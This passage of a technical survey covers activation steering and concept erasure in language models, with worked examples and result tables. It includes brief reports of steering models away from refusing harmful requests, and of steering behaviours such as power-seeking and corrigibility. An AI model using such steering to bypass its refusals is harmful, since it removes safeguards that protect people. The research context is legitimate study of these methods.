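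They also call the loss of accuracy moderate, but at 95 per cent it was 26 points. (The table uses accuracies from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different ones, with a fall from 75.9 to 75.1 per cent for the balanced data and an accuracy of 63.5 per cent at the other extreme.) A simple example explains the loss. Suppose a representation is 1 for positive tweets and −1 for negative ones, and contains no other information about dialect. At a share of 95 per cent, the mean is 0.9 for African-American English and −0.9 for Standard American English, so mean matching adds 1.8 to every tweet in Standard American English. Most negative tweets are in that dialect, and they move from −1 to 0.8, close to the positive tweets at 1. MiMiC makes the same shift because the two dialects have the same variance.

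The steering has treated a difference in sentiment as a difference in dialect. The theorem of He et al. describes the same conflict for erasure. Accuracy before steering rose from 84.5 to 90.7 per cent as dialect became a better clue to sentiment, so part of it was also presumably due to dialect, and the edit is meant to remove that part.

### Toxicity

For text generation, Singh and colleagues fitted both steering maps to online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then edited GPT-2 Large's last hidden representation at each step of generation, using the nearest-mean rule. They used the prompts and toxicity measure described in the previous section. The table adds MiMiC and several methods that use training, gradients or retrieval, with figures that Singh and colleagues took from Pozzobon and colleagues (2023).

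| Method | What it uses | Highest toxicity, averaged over prompts | Perplexity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.39 | 24.66 |
| Mean matching | Two means | 0.33 | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | Two means and two covariances | 0.29 | 30.7 |
| PPLM | Gradients during generation | 0.38 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 30.27 |
| GeDi | An extra model trained on labelled text | 0.24 | 48.12 |
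| UDDIA | Gradients during generation | 0.24 | 26.83 |
| Goodtriever | Look-up in stores of toxic and non-toxic text | 0.22 | 27.11 |
| DExperts | Two extra fine-tuned models | 0.21 | 27.15 |

MiMiC reduced toxicity by about 25 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for mean matching, but it also made the text less fluent. Its results were close to those of DAPT, which retrains the whole model. DExperts, Goodtriever and UDDIA all produced less toxic and more fluent text than MiMiC, so its main advantage is that it takes little compute, since it needs no gradients and no second model.

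Mean matching at the last hidden representation adds a fixed amount to each token's score, provided no further normalisation comes between the two. A swear word's score therefore falls by the same amount in every context. MiMiC multiplies the representation by A, so its adjustment depends on the context, which may be why it removed more toxicity.

MiMiC can also do more damage than mean matching. When Singh and colleagues applied it to every representation, including those nearer the non-toxic mean, toxicity fell to 0.17, lower than for any method in the table, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.6 to 54.0. Mean matching on every representation raised perplexity only to 23.65. With the nearest-mean rule, MiMiC raised it only to 24.2, so MiMiC depends far more than mean matching on choosing the right inputs.

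### Fitting the map

Singh and colleagues suggest that their toxicity results fell short of the best methods because they fitted the maps to the last token of each complete comment but applied them at every token during generation. Vectors in the middle of a sentence may have a different mean and covariance. In the one-dimensional example, if toxic vectors in mid-sentence had mean 1 instead of 0, MiMiC would give them mean 3.5 and mean matching would give them mean 4. MiMiC halves the error here because it shrinks the data, but the error would grow in a direction that MiMiC stretches.

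MiMiC also needs more data than mean matching because it estimates a covariance matrix as well as a mean. In 768 dimensions, the mean has 768 entries and the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, prove that the error of the estimated transport map shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

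Errors in the estimated covariance can be large at realistic sample sizes. If a class has variance 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the variance estimated from 3,072 examples in 768 dimensions will range from about 0.25 in some directions to 2.25 in others. With 76,800 examples, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21. MiMiC stretches or shrinks the data to correct these errors as if they were real differences between the classes, so it matches the covariances exactly on the sample but only approximately on new inputs. Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2's representations to 768 dimensions for the biographies, which makes the covariance easier to estimate.

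When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the sample has no variance in some directions, so S has no inverse. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, therefore adds a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, 10⁻⁵ in the bias experiments and 10⁻⁷ in the toxicity experiments. This makes it possible to compute the formula, but the result may still be poor.

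The earlier example, where the label is the sign of x₁x₂, is an extreme case. The source class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target class of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A quarter turn would match the two classes exactly. With 10⁻⁵ added to the diagonal, the formula instead sends both source points almost exactly to (0, 0). It would also multiply a new input's component along (1, −1) by about 447, because the source points don't vary in that direction and the formula uses the added 10⁻⁵ as their variance. Real classes usually overlap far more than these, but small samples in many dimensions create the same kind of risk.

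### Transport on newer models

Most later transport methods avoid the full covariance matrix. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate map to each component of the representation. Its method, Linear-AcT, sorts a component's source and target values separately, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares. If the source values are 2, −2 and 0 and the target values are 4, 3 and 2, the pairs are (−2, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 4), and the line is again 3 + h/2.

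Linear-AcT needs only two numbers per component, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions, compared with 590,592 for a full matrix and shift. Because it ignores the covariances between components, it changes nothing in the product example, where each component has the same distribution in both classes.

Linear-AcT also differs from MiMiC in how it treats tokens and layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps to averages over all the tokens of a text, which they found more robust than using the last token. They edit many layers, and fit each layer's maps with the earlier layers' maps already applied. When suppressing a concept, they leave values outside the range of the source sample unchanged, because the fitted line is least reliable there.

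The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the truthfulness test used TruthfulQA, multiple-choice questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Mean-AcT is the same method with a shift in place of the fitted line. ITI shifts the representation along a direction derived from a linear classifier.

| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B |
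|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.17% | 5.80% | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| ITI | 0.74% | 1.60% | 24.53% | 30.11% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 1.38% | 25.07% | 32.88% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 1.35% | 26.00% | 33.22% |

Matching the spread made no measurable difference to toxicity. It improved truthfulness on Gemma by about one point, while the difference on Llama was within the variation between runs. Linear-AcT reduced general ability only slightly. In the toxicity test, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent on Llama. These figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2, which were obtained with different prompts and a different measure of toxicity. But they suggest that most of the effect comes from shifting the mean, at least when the method ignores covariances between components.

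The clearest benefit of matching the spread was that it made the steering strength easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma to write about seven chosen concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found the concept in 87 per cent of the sentences. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5 and ITI at about 5. The theoretical strength doesn't work for every such method, however. MidSteer is also derived from an optimality theorem, but at its exact strength it had practically no effect on the text of Llama 2.

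Rodríguez and colleagues found that most components have distributions with a single peak, which suits a straight-line map, and they leave distributions with several peaks to future work. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) addresses these with a method called CHaRS. According to *One Vector or Many?* (2026), CHaRS divides the source and target representations into clusters and computes a transport plan between them. Insults and threats, for example, might form separate clusters that need different shifts. With one cluster, CHaRS reduces to the difference of means, so it adapts to the shape of the data through its clusters rather than a covariance matrix.

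CHaRS uses entropic transport, which adds a penalty that favours spreading the mass from each source over several targets. *Entropic Optimal Transport between Unbalanced Gaussian Measures has a Closed Form* (Janati, Muzellec and colleagues, 2020) shows that this version also has an exact formula for Gaussians that stays differentiable even when the covariances lack full rank. *One Vector or Many?* examines how much the transport plan adds to a plain difference of means, and whether the maps still work on models whose weights have been compressed to eight or four bits, since compression changes the representations.

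*SAKE* (2025) uses the full Gaussian map to edit facts. It collects the last token's final hidden state for many prompts about a fact and fits the map from this source distribution to a target distribution for the edited fact. It then applies the map only to the last token of new prompts about the same fact. This avoids the mismatch in the toxicity experiment, which fitted the map to last tokens but applied it to every token.

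Other methods fit the edit differently. *LinEAS* (2025) learns it end to end with a loss that compares distributions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) weights the training examples differently to disturb unrelated reasoning as little as possible. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the covariance to find steering directions. It reports better overall results than six other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with each method at its best strength from a common grid. The score combines how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the answer is and how well it follows the instruction, so a method can't win by expressing the concept strongly at the expense of the other two.

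## Erasing a concept in kernel space

A concept that depends on a product of components can still be detected when the class means are equal. In the earlier example with points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the label is the sign of x₁x₂, the means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Kernel erasure maps each vector to a longer one that includes such products, then applies a linear eraser to the longer vector.

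### A product becomes a direction

The degree-2 polynomial kernel compares two vectors by

k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)²

With two components, expanding the square shows that this equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), where

Φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂, √2x₁, √2x₂, 1)

The kernel's feature map Φ sends each input x to a vector Φ(x) in feature space. For the four points, the third feature is √2 for both positive points and −√2 for both negative ones, while the other five features have the same average in both classes. Deleting the third feature therefore makes the class means equal, which linearly guards the label in feature space.

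A nonlinear classifier can still recover the label after the deletion by multiplying the remaining features √2x₁ and √2x₂. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kernel erasers in general have this limitation, because deleting a concept linearly in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method and the one in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) aim to protect against nonlinear classifiers more broadly.

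A kernel avoids the need to write out the features. For vectors with 300 components, the degree-3 polynomial kernel has 4,590,551 features, but computing the kernel takes one inner product and a cube. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has infinitely many features, and γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. An eraser can work in such spaces as long as every step needs only inner products.

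### A game between a projection and a classifier

The kernel eraser adapts R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up as a game. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear classifier to make its loss ℓ small. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P, which deletes a fixed number of directions, to make the same loss large:

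min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is a representation and yₙ is its label. With squared error, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between representation and label. Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for logistic regression, so they used gradient steps.

Gradient steps run into a difficulty, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, one projection deletes x₁ and another deletes x₂, but their average halves both components and deletes nothing. R-LACE therefore lets P be any average of projections. These averages form a convex set, the Fantope, which contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. (The paper prints the number of dimensions deleted, which is the sum for I − P.) The algorithm repeats these steps:

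1. Hold P fixed and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

Shrinking a direction doesn't erase it, so the final P must be close to a true projection. Ravfogel and colleagues report that it was.

A linear classifier could at first predict perfectly whether a GloVe word vector was labelled male-biased or female-biased. Its accuracy fell to almost 50 per cent after R-LACE deleted one direction, whereas INLP had not reduced it to chance after deleting 20. But after R-LACE, a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a small neural network both still predicted gender with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

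Restricting the eraser to a projection also avoided a weakness of ordinary adversarial training. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on biographies against a neural-network adversary, the adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, but a newly trained classifier still predicted gender with 99.6 per cent accuracy. After R-LACE removed one direction from the vectors of an unmodified BERT, a new linear classifier was 52.5 per cent accurate, about what it would get by always guessing the more common gender.

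The game is no longer needed for two classes and linear classifiers with a constant term, because the theorem behind LEACE shows that deleting the difference of means is enough. The same reasoning applies in a feature space, where the eraser could delete the difference between the classes' average features. Akbari and colleagues describe kSAL, the kernel version of SAL, which works from the covariance in this way.

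### Playing the game with kernels

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, moved the game into a feature space and deleted one direction there. If P deletes the direction w, the classifier's score is

θ·Px = θ·x − (θ·w)(w·x)/(w·w)

The right-hand side contains only inner products. In feature space, x becomes Φ(x), and θ and w may have infinitely many components, so the computer needs a finite way to store them. A representer lemma provides one. It shows that both players can restrict themselves to weighted sums of the training features:

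w = Σₙ αₙΦ(xₙ) and θ = Σₙ βₙΦ(xₙ)

The intuition is fairly simple. A part of θ perpendicular to every training feature adds nothing to any score in the original data. A part of w outside their span turns the deletion of a direction into a partial shrinking of the training features, which a classifier can undo. So with N training examples, the two players choose 2N numbers, and the score of any vector x is

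Σₙ βₙk(xₙ, x) − c Σₙ αₙk(xₙ, x), with c = (βᵀKα)/(αᵀKα)

where K is the Gram matrix, the N × N table of kernel values between training examples.

Ravfogel and colleagues say that evaluating this game takes N⁴ operations, because their formula uses a separate N × N matrix for each pair of examples. With their 7,350 training words, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per evaluation. But the sums factor in the form above, so evaluating all the scores takes on the order of N² operations, or about 54 million. The amount of computation is therefore less of an obstacle than they suggest. The game is still not convex in α, though, and the Fantope helps only if the features are available as ordinary vectors.

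The Nyström approximation supplies such vectors. It picks L training examples as landmarks and gives each one an L-dimensional feature vector, so that the inner products of these feature vectors equal the kernel values between landmarks. If the landmarks' Gram matrix has the eigendecomposition UΣUᵀ, the feature vectors are the rows of UΣ^½. The method computes the features of any other vector from its kernel values with the landmarks.

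For the four points, the Gram matrix has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 12, 8, 8 and 8. The features are, up to a rotation,

(√3, √2x₁x₂, √2x₁, √2x₂)

Two equal points have inner product 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, and any two different points have inner product 1, as required. Four features therefore replace the original six without loss on these points, and deleting the second of the four erases the label. For the word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used 1,024 features and ran R-LACE on them as if they were ordinary representations. When a kernel has millions of features, or infinitely many, 1,024 can only approximate it.

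### Returning to the original space

The projection produces a point PΦ(x) in feature space, but a language model needs a vector in its own space. Finding a vector whose features match a given point is called the pre-image problem, and it usually has no exact solution. In the six-feature example, (1, 1) has features (1, 1, √2, √2, √2, 1), and deleting the third leaves (1, 1, 0, √2, √2, 1). No vector has these features, because the fourth and fifth require x₁ = x₂ = 1, which would make the third √2.

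Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network f to find an approximate answer. It takes the original vector x and returns an edited one, and its training minimises

‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖²

The first term penalises distance from the projected features, and the second penalises any component the edited vector still has along the deleted direction. The network adds its output to x, so it only has to learn the change.

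This fails badly on the four points. The vector that minimises the two terms for (1, 1) is about (0.69, 0.69), and the other three points shrink towards the centre by the same amount. The product x₁x₂ becomes 0.48 or −0.48 instead of 1 or −1, so a classifier with the same kernel still gets every label right. A better edit would send (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the other two points to (−1, 0), which hides the label completely and preserves x₁. But each of these moves has a loss of 3, compared with 1.84 for shrinking, because the objective measures closeness in feature space, and a vector can be close while keeping the sign of the product.

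### Gender in word vectors

The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, rescaled to length 1. Ravfogel and colleagues labeled words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he" and kept the 7,500 words at each end. The labels therefore follow a linear rule, and the experiment measured how well classifiers could recover them after the edit. It did not test for every kind of gender information the vectors might contain.

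They erased gender using polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace, linear and sigmoid kernels, and two kernel mixtures, one with equal weights and one with weights learned by the EasyMKL algorithm. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but sums absolute differences between components. They then mapped the vectors back to the original space and trained new classifiers, the adversaries, on them. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel were more than 99 per cent accurate. The table gives accuracy after erasure, where chance is about 50 per cent. In the second column, the adversary has the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The other adversaries have fixed settings that differ from the eraser's.

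| Kernel of the eraser | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| EasyMKL mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 97% |
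| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

Each eraser worked at least partly against a classifier that used the same kernel. Polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace classifiers with other settings lost little accuracy, and a neural network with a single hidden layer recovered gender 97 per cent of the time whichever kernel had been used for erasure. Linear erasure protected about as well against these nonlinear classifiers as erasure with any of the nonlinear kernels, so the nonlinear kernels added almost no protection except against classifiers that matched them.

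A sigmoid-kernel adversary, which the table omits, scored 49 per cent after every kind of erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues call this surprising. A likely explanation is that this adversary is close to a linear classifier and fails for the same reason. Its kernel is tanh(γx·y) with γ = 0.01, which is almost a straight line for vectors of about length 1.

The averages in the second column also hide a strong pattern across values of γ, so the next table gives accuracy for each value. In the first three columns of results, the eraser and the adversary use the same settings. The last column gives the accuracy of the adversary from the transfer test after erasure with the same type of kernel.

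| Kernel | Low γ | Middle γ | High γ | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 49% (0.05) | 65% (0.1) | 92% (0.15) | 98% (0.5) |
| Gaussian | 49% (0.1) | 68% (0.15) | 89% (0.2) | 96% (0.3) |
| Laplace | 62% (0.1) | 77% (0.15) | 88% (0.2) | 94% (0.3) |

Erasure protected well against the same kernel only when γ was low. On vectors of length 1, a Gaussian kernel with low γ is close to a constant plus a multiple of the inner product, so its classifier behaves much like a linear one. As γ rises, nonlinear features get more weight, and erasure fails even against a classifier that uses the same kernel. All the adversaries in the transfer test had a higher γ than any of the erasers of their type. They may therefore have succeeded more because they could make greater use of nonlinear features than because the kernels were mismatched.

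### Two causes of failure

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the projection before returning to the original space. A new linear classifier on the projected kernel features was right 50.59 per cent of the time, compared with 50.58 per cent for always guessing the more common label, so the projection worked. After the return to the original space, classifiers with the same kernel reached up to 93 per cent accuracy, so the protection was lost in that step. The likely cause is the network's imperfect pre-images. The kernel approximation may also contribute, because the eraser worked with 1,024 features while the later classifiers used the exact kernel.

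The error of the pre-images, measured as the squared distance between the intended features and those of the edited vector, averaged 1.81 per cent of the squared length of the intended features and ranged from 0.45 to 7.94 per cent. But most of that length may be common to all words. When γ is 0.1, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a Gaussian kernel value of about 0.82, compared with 1 for a vector and itself. Only about 18 per cent of the squared length then distinguishes one word from another, and an error of 1.81 per cent is a tenth of that. If gender occupies a small part of that 18 per cent, the error could easily contain it.

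The other cause of failure would remain even if the erased features could be mapped back to input space perfectly. Take the eight points whose three components are each 1 or −1, and let the label be the sign of x₁x₂x₃. Every feature of the degree-2 kernel has the same average in both classes, so an eraser with that kernel has nothing to delete and leaves the points unchanged. There is no pre-image error, but a classifier with a degree-3 kernel can use the product x₁x₂x₃ to predict the label perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that erasure fails to transfer because changing a kernel or its settings changes the features, so deleting a concept from one set of features need not delete it from another.

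This explanation needs a qualification for Gaussian and Laplace kernels because they are characteristic, which means that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. If the return to word vectors were perfect, the edited male-biased and female-biased words would have equal average features under one Gaussian kernel. They would then have the same distribution, and no classifier could tell them apart. In practice, the averages are only approximately equal. A kernel with low γ gives little weight to complicated features, so a difference that is tiny under that kernel may be large under one with higher γ, or detectable by a neural network.

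The experiment tests what Ravfogel and colleagues call the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis, after reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the technical name for a kernel's feature space. It holds that some kernel's feature space contains the whole concept, so that erasing the concept there would stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering it. None of the kernels they tried came close, which is good evidence against kernel erasure as a practical method. But they tried only a few settings of each kernel, with one concept, one approximation and one design of pre-image network. A failure in mapping back to the original space is also weak evidence about what the feature space contained, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis for every kernel.

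### Associations and damage

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures gender bias without a classifier. It measures whether men's names are closer than women's names to one group of words, such as scientific terms, and further from another, such as artistic terms. Its statistic d is zero when there is no such difference. In the test with science and art, erasure reduced d from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including 0.74 with the linear kernel. This is less surprising than the classifier results, because WEAT compares words by cosine similarity, the inner product of their vectors rescaled to length 1, and a linear edit can already change most of what such a test measures.

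The edits did little other damage. Ravfogel and colleagues compared cosine similarities with human similarity ratings for the 999 word pairs in SimLex-999. The correlation was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. For the biographies, they erased gender from BERT's vectors with a Gaussian kernel and trained a linear classifier to predict profession. Its accuracy fell from 76.93 to 74.19 per cent. In the earlier linear study, R-LACE lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points when it deleted one direction, although the two studies started from different baselines. The nonlinear kernels gave the word vectors no broader protection, so it is hard to see what benefit the extra loss of accuracy would bring.

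### Kernels for steering

Steering requires less of a kernel than erasure does, because an eraser must stop every classifier in some class from recovering the concept, while a steering method only has to move the representation far enough in a useful direction. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers tried several ways of steering with kernels.

The most cautious approach uses a kernel only to find an ordinary steering vector. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does this with Recursive Feature Machines, which fit a kernel regression f that predicts the concept from the representation. The method then averages the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the data, uses this average to adjust the kernel, and repeats the fit. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, which is the direction in which the prediction changes most. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large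 Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) include the same procedure among their methods for extracting vectors.

This procedure needs no pre-image because it returns a direction in the original space. But it may fail to single out a useful direction for a concept like the sign of x₁x₂. If f(x) = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), and averaging its outer product with itself over the four points gives the identity matrix. All directions are then tied for the top eigenvector. Adding (2, −2) would move both positive points to the negative class and no multiple of (1, 0) would, but the matrix does not distinguish between these directions.

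Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, steer inside the feature space. They use a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3 and kernel principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in feature space along which the data vary most. Write φ for the map into this reduced space, ψ for an approximate return, and z for the difference of class means there, rescaled to length 1. The steered representation is

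x + ψ(φ(x) + αz) − ψ(φ(x))

Subtracting ψ(φ(x)) compensates for errors in mapping back from kernel space. The edit depends only on the difference between two pre-images, whose errors may partly cancel. When the strength α is zero, the result is exactly x, however inaccurate ψ is. An eraser couldn't safely add back the part of x that ψ fails to recover, because that part may contain the information the eraser is meant to remove.

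Raval and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used multiple-choice questions about four behaviours and measured by how many percentage points steering raised the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
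| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Curveball steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons. On Phi, linear steering had hardly any effect, so it was a weak baseline there. The same strength also corresponds to different distances in the two spaces, so the range of strengths tested could explain part of the gap. The advantage disappeared in open-ended writing, where a judge model rated outputs for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. It rated linear steering higher in four of eight comparisons and Curveball higher in three, with one tie. On Llama, linear steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for Curveball.

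Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid the pre-image problem altogether. They score each representation by its average similarity to examples of the target class minus its average similarity to examples of the source class:

Π(x) = average of k(x, target example) − average of k(x, source example)

They then move x a fixed distance in the direction in which this score rises fastest. The move takes place in the original space, so nothing has to be converted back from kernel space. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y, that direction is the difference of means for every x, so the method reduces to ordinary steering. With a Gaussian kernel, examples near x count for more than distant ones, so the direction depends on x.

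In the four-point example, if the positive points are the source class and the negative points are the target class, the difference of means is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. The degree-2 kernel gives the score −4x₁x₂, which correctly rises as the product becomes negative. The gradient of this score is (−4x₂, −4x₁). From (1.1, 0.9), adding a quarter of the gradient leads to (0.2, −0.2), which is already on the target side. But from (1, 1), the same step leads to (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes and the method stops halfway between the target points.

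Abdullaev and colleagues point out that the score is the witness function of a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. With a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, and unlimited data, it is zero everywhere only if the two classes have identical distributions. So whenever the classes differ, even if their means are equal, the score isn't flat everywhere and provides some signal for steering. This doesn't guarantee that a step of a given length will change the model's behaviour.

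In one test, Gemma 2 9B answered multiple-choice questions under a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour being tested. For each behaviour, the table gives the average probability of the answer that matches it, over 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | No steering | Difference of means | Curveball | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
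| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Myopic reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

The kernel method gained about 9 to 11 points over the difference of means on three behaviours and less than one point on AI coordination. No method had a real effect on the last two behaviours. In another test, Abdullaev and colleagues steered three models to stop refusing harmful requests. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the kernel method succeeded on 96 of 100 prompts and the difference of means on 91. With Gemma, they succeeded on 86 and 76, and with Llama 3.1 8B, both succeeded on 94. With only 100 prompts, the five-point difference on Qwen could easily be due to chance. Curveball steering had almost no effect in this test, but it had only 256 examples to learn from, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 in its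 original evaluation.

The kernel method compares each representation with all the stored examples, and Abdullaev and colleagues tried to approximate this using the Nyström method with 64 landmarks. With this approximation, success on harmful requests fell from 96 to 22 per cent on Qwen and from 94 to 3 per cent on Llama, while the probability for corrigibility rose from 43 to 52 per cent. Each version used the layer and strength that worked best for it on validation data, so these figures compare tuned methods and don't isolate the approximation error. They do show that an approximate kernel can behave quite differently from the exact one. Abdullaev and colleagues also leave open how to choose a kernel for a given task, a problem that had already come up in the gender experiment.

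## Erasing a concept from nonlinear classifiers in general

LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from predicting the concept, and kernel erasure failed against classifiers with other kernels. To stop every classifier, an edited representation must be statistically independent of the concept, which means that the edited vectors must have the same distribution in every class, not just the same mean and covariance.

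### Independence and its price

If two equally common classes still have different distributions after an edit, some region of the space contains a larger share of one class than of the other, say 30 per cent of the plurals and 20 per cent of the singulars. A classifier that only checks whether a vector lies in that region can give "plural" a probability of 0.6 inside it and about 0.47 outside, which gives a lower expected cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. If the distributions are identical, no such region exists, and seeing the vector never changes the probability of either label.

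The mutual information I(R; Z) between the edited representation R and the concept label Z is the amount, in bits, by which the best possible classifier lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess. It is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. A probe can only give a lower bound on it, because a better classifier may exist.

Independence has a cost whenever the concept is associated with something worth keeping. Let Y be a task label, suppose that Y and Z are both binary and balanced, and suppose that they agree for 90 per cent of examples. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify a label, and Y on its own has an entropy of 1 bit. If R is independent of Z, then

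I(R; Y) ≤ I(R; Y, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; Y | Z) = I(R; Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known:

H(Y | Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So R can keep at most 0.47 of the 1 bit about the task.

Even this overstates what R can keep, because R can supply all 0.47 bits only to someone who also knows Z. For example, if R records only whether the two labels agree, it is independent of Z and reveals Y completely to anyone who knows Z, but gives no information about Y on its own. Without Z, R can keep at most 0.2 bits. Only 10 per cent of the examples with Z = 0 have Y = 1, and R must have the same distribution in both groups, so a value of R that guarantees Y = 1 can cover at most 10 per cent of each group. The same limit applies to a value that guarantees Y = 0. In the remaining 80 per cent of cases Y equals Z, so R cannot reveal Y without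 revealing Z. The best classifier that predicts Y from R is therefore right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that uses Z alone.

The association measure β that He and colleagues use is 0.8 here, the difference between 90 and 10 per cent. For balanced labels in general, an independent representation can keep at most 1 − |β| bits about the task and allow an accuracy of at most 1 − |β|/2. If the labels are unrelated, the representation can be independent without losing any information about the task.

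### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of the whole original representation X can survive, without choosing a task. Its theorem is that if R is independent of Z, then

I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

The theorem assumes that the eraser receives only X and not the label. It also assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and labels, that there are more representations than labels, and that no representation occurs under two labels, so X determines the label. These assumptions fit a fixed vocabulary of word vectors fairly well, but they fit new texts much less well, because the eraser was built without their vectors.

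In the first toy example, the four words "keys", "key", "cats" and "cat" each have probability ¼. Specifying a word takes 2 bits, of which 1 is its number, so a representation independent of number can keep at most 1 bit. The oblique projection in that example reached this limit by pairing each plural with its own singular. Pairing "keys" with "cat" and "cats" with "key" would also keep 1 bit, but the result would contain no information about the noun. The theorem limits only the amount of information, so an eraser that reaches the limit may still keep nothing useful.

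The paper shows that an eraser can reach the limit when the class distributions are permutations of each other, as they are here. Otherwise, according to the paper, perfect erasure is still possible but the limit cannot be reached. In that case, its method uses one output distribution for all classes and assigns representations to outputs at random, in a way that loses as little information as it can.

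A few extra output values are enough to reach the limit, so that conclusion is too pessimistic. Suppose "keys" and "cats" each make up half of the plurals, while "key" makes up three quarters of the singulars and "cat" one quarter.

| Word | Share of its class | Output |
|---|---|---|
| keys | ½ | r₁ |
| cats | ½ | r₂ or r₃, equally often |
| key | ¾ | r₁ two thirds of the time, r₂ one third |
| cat | ¼ | r₃ |

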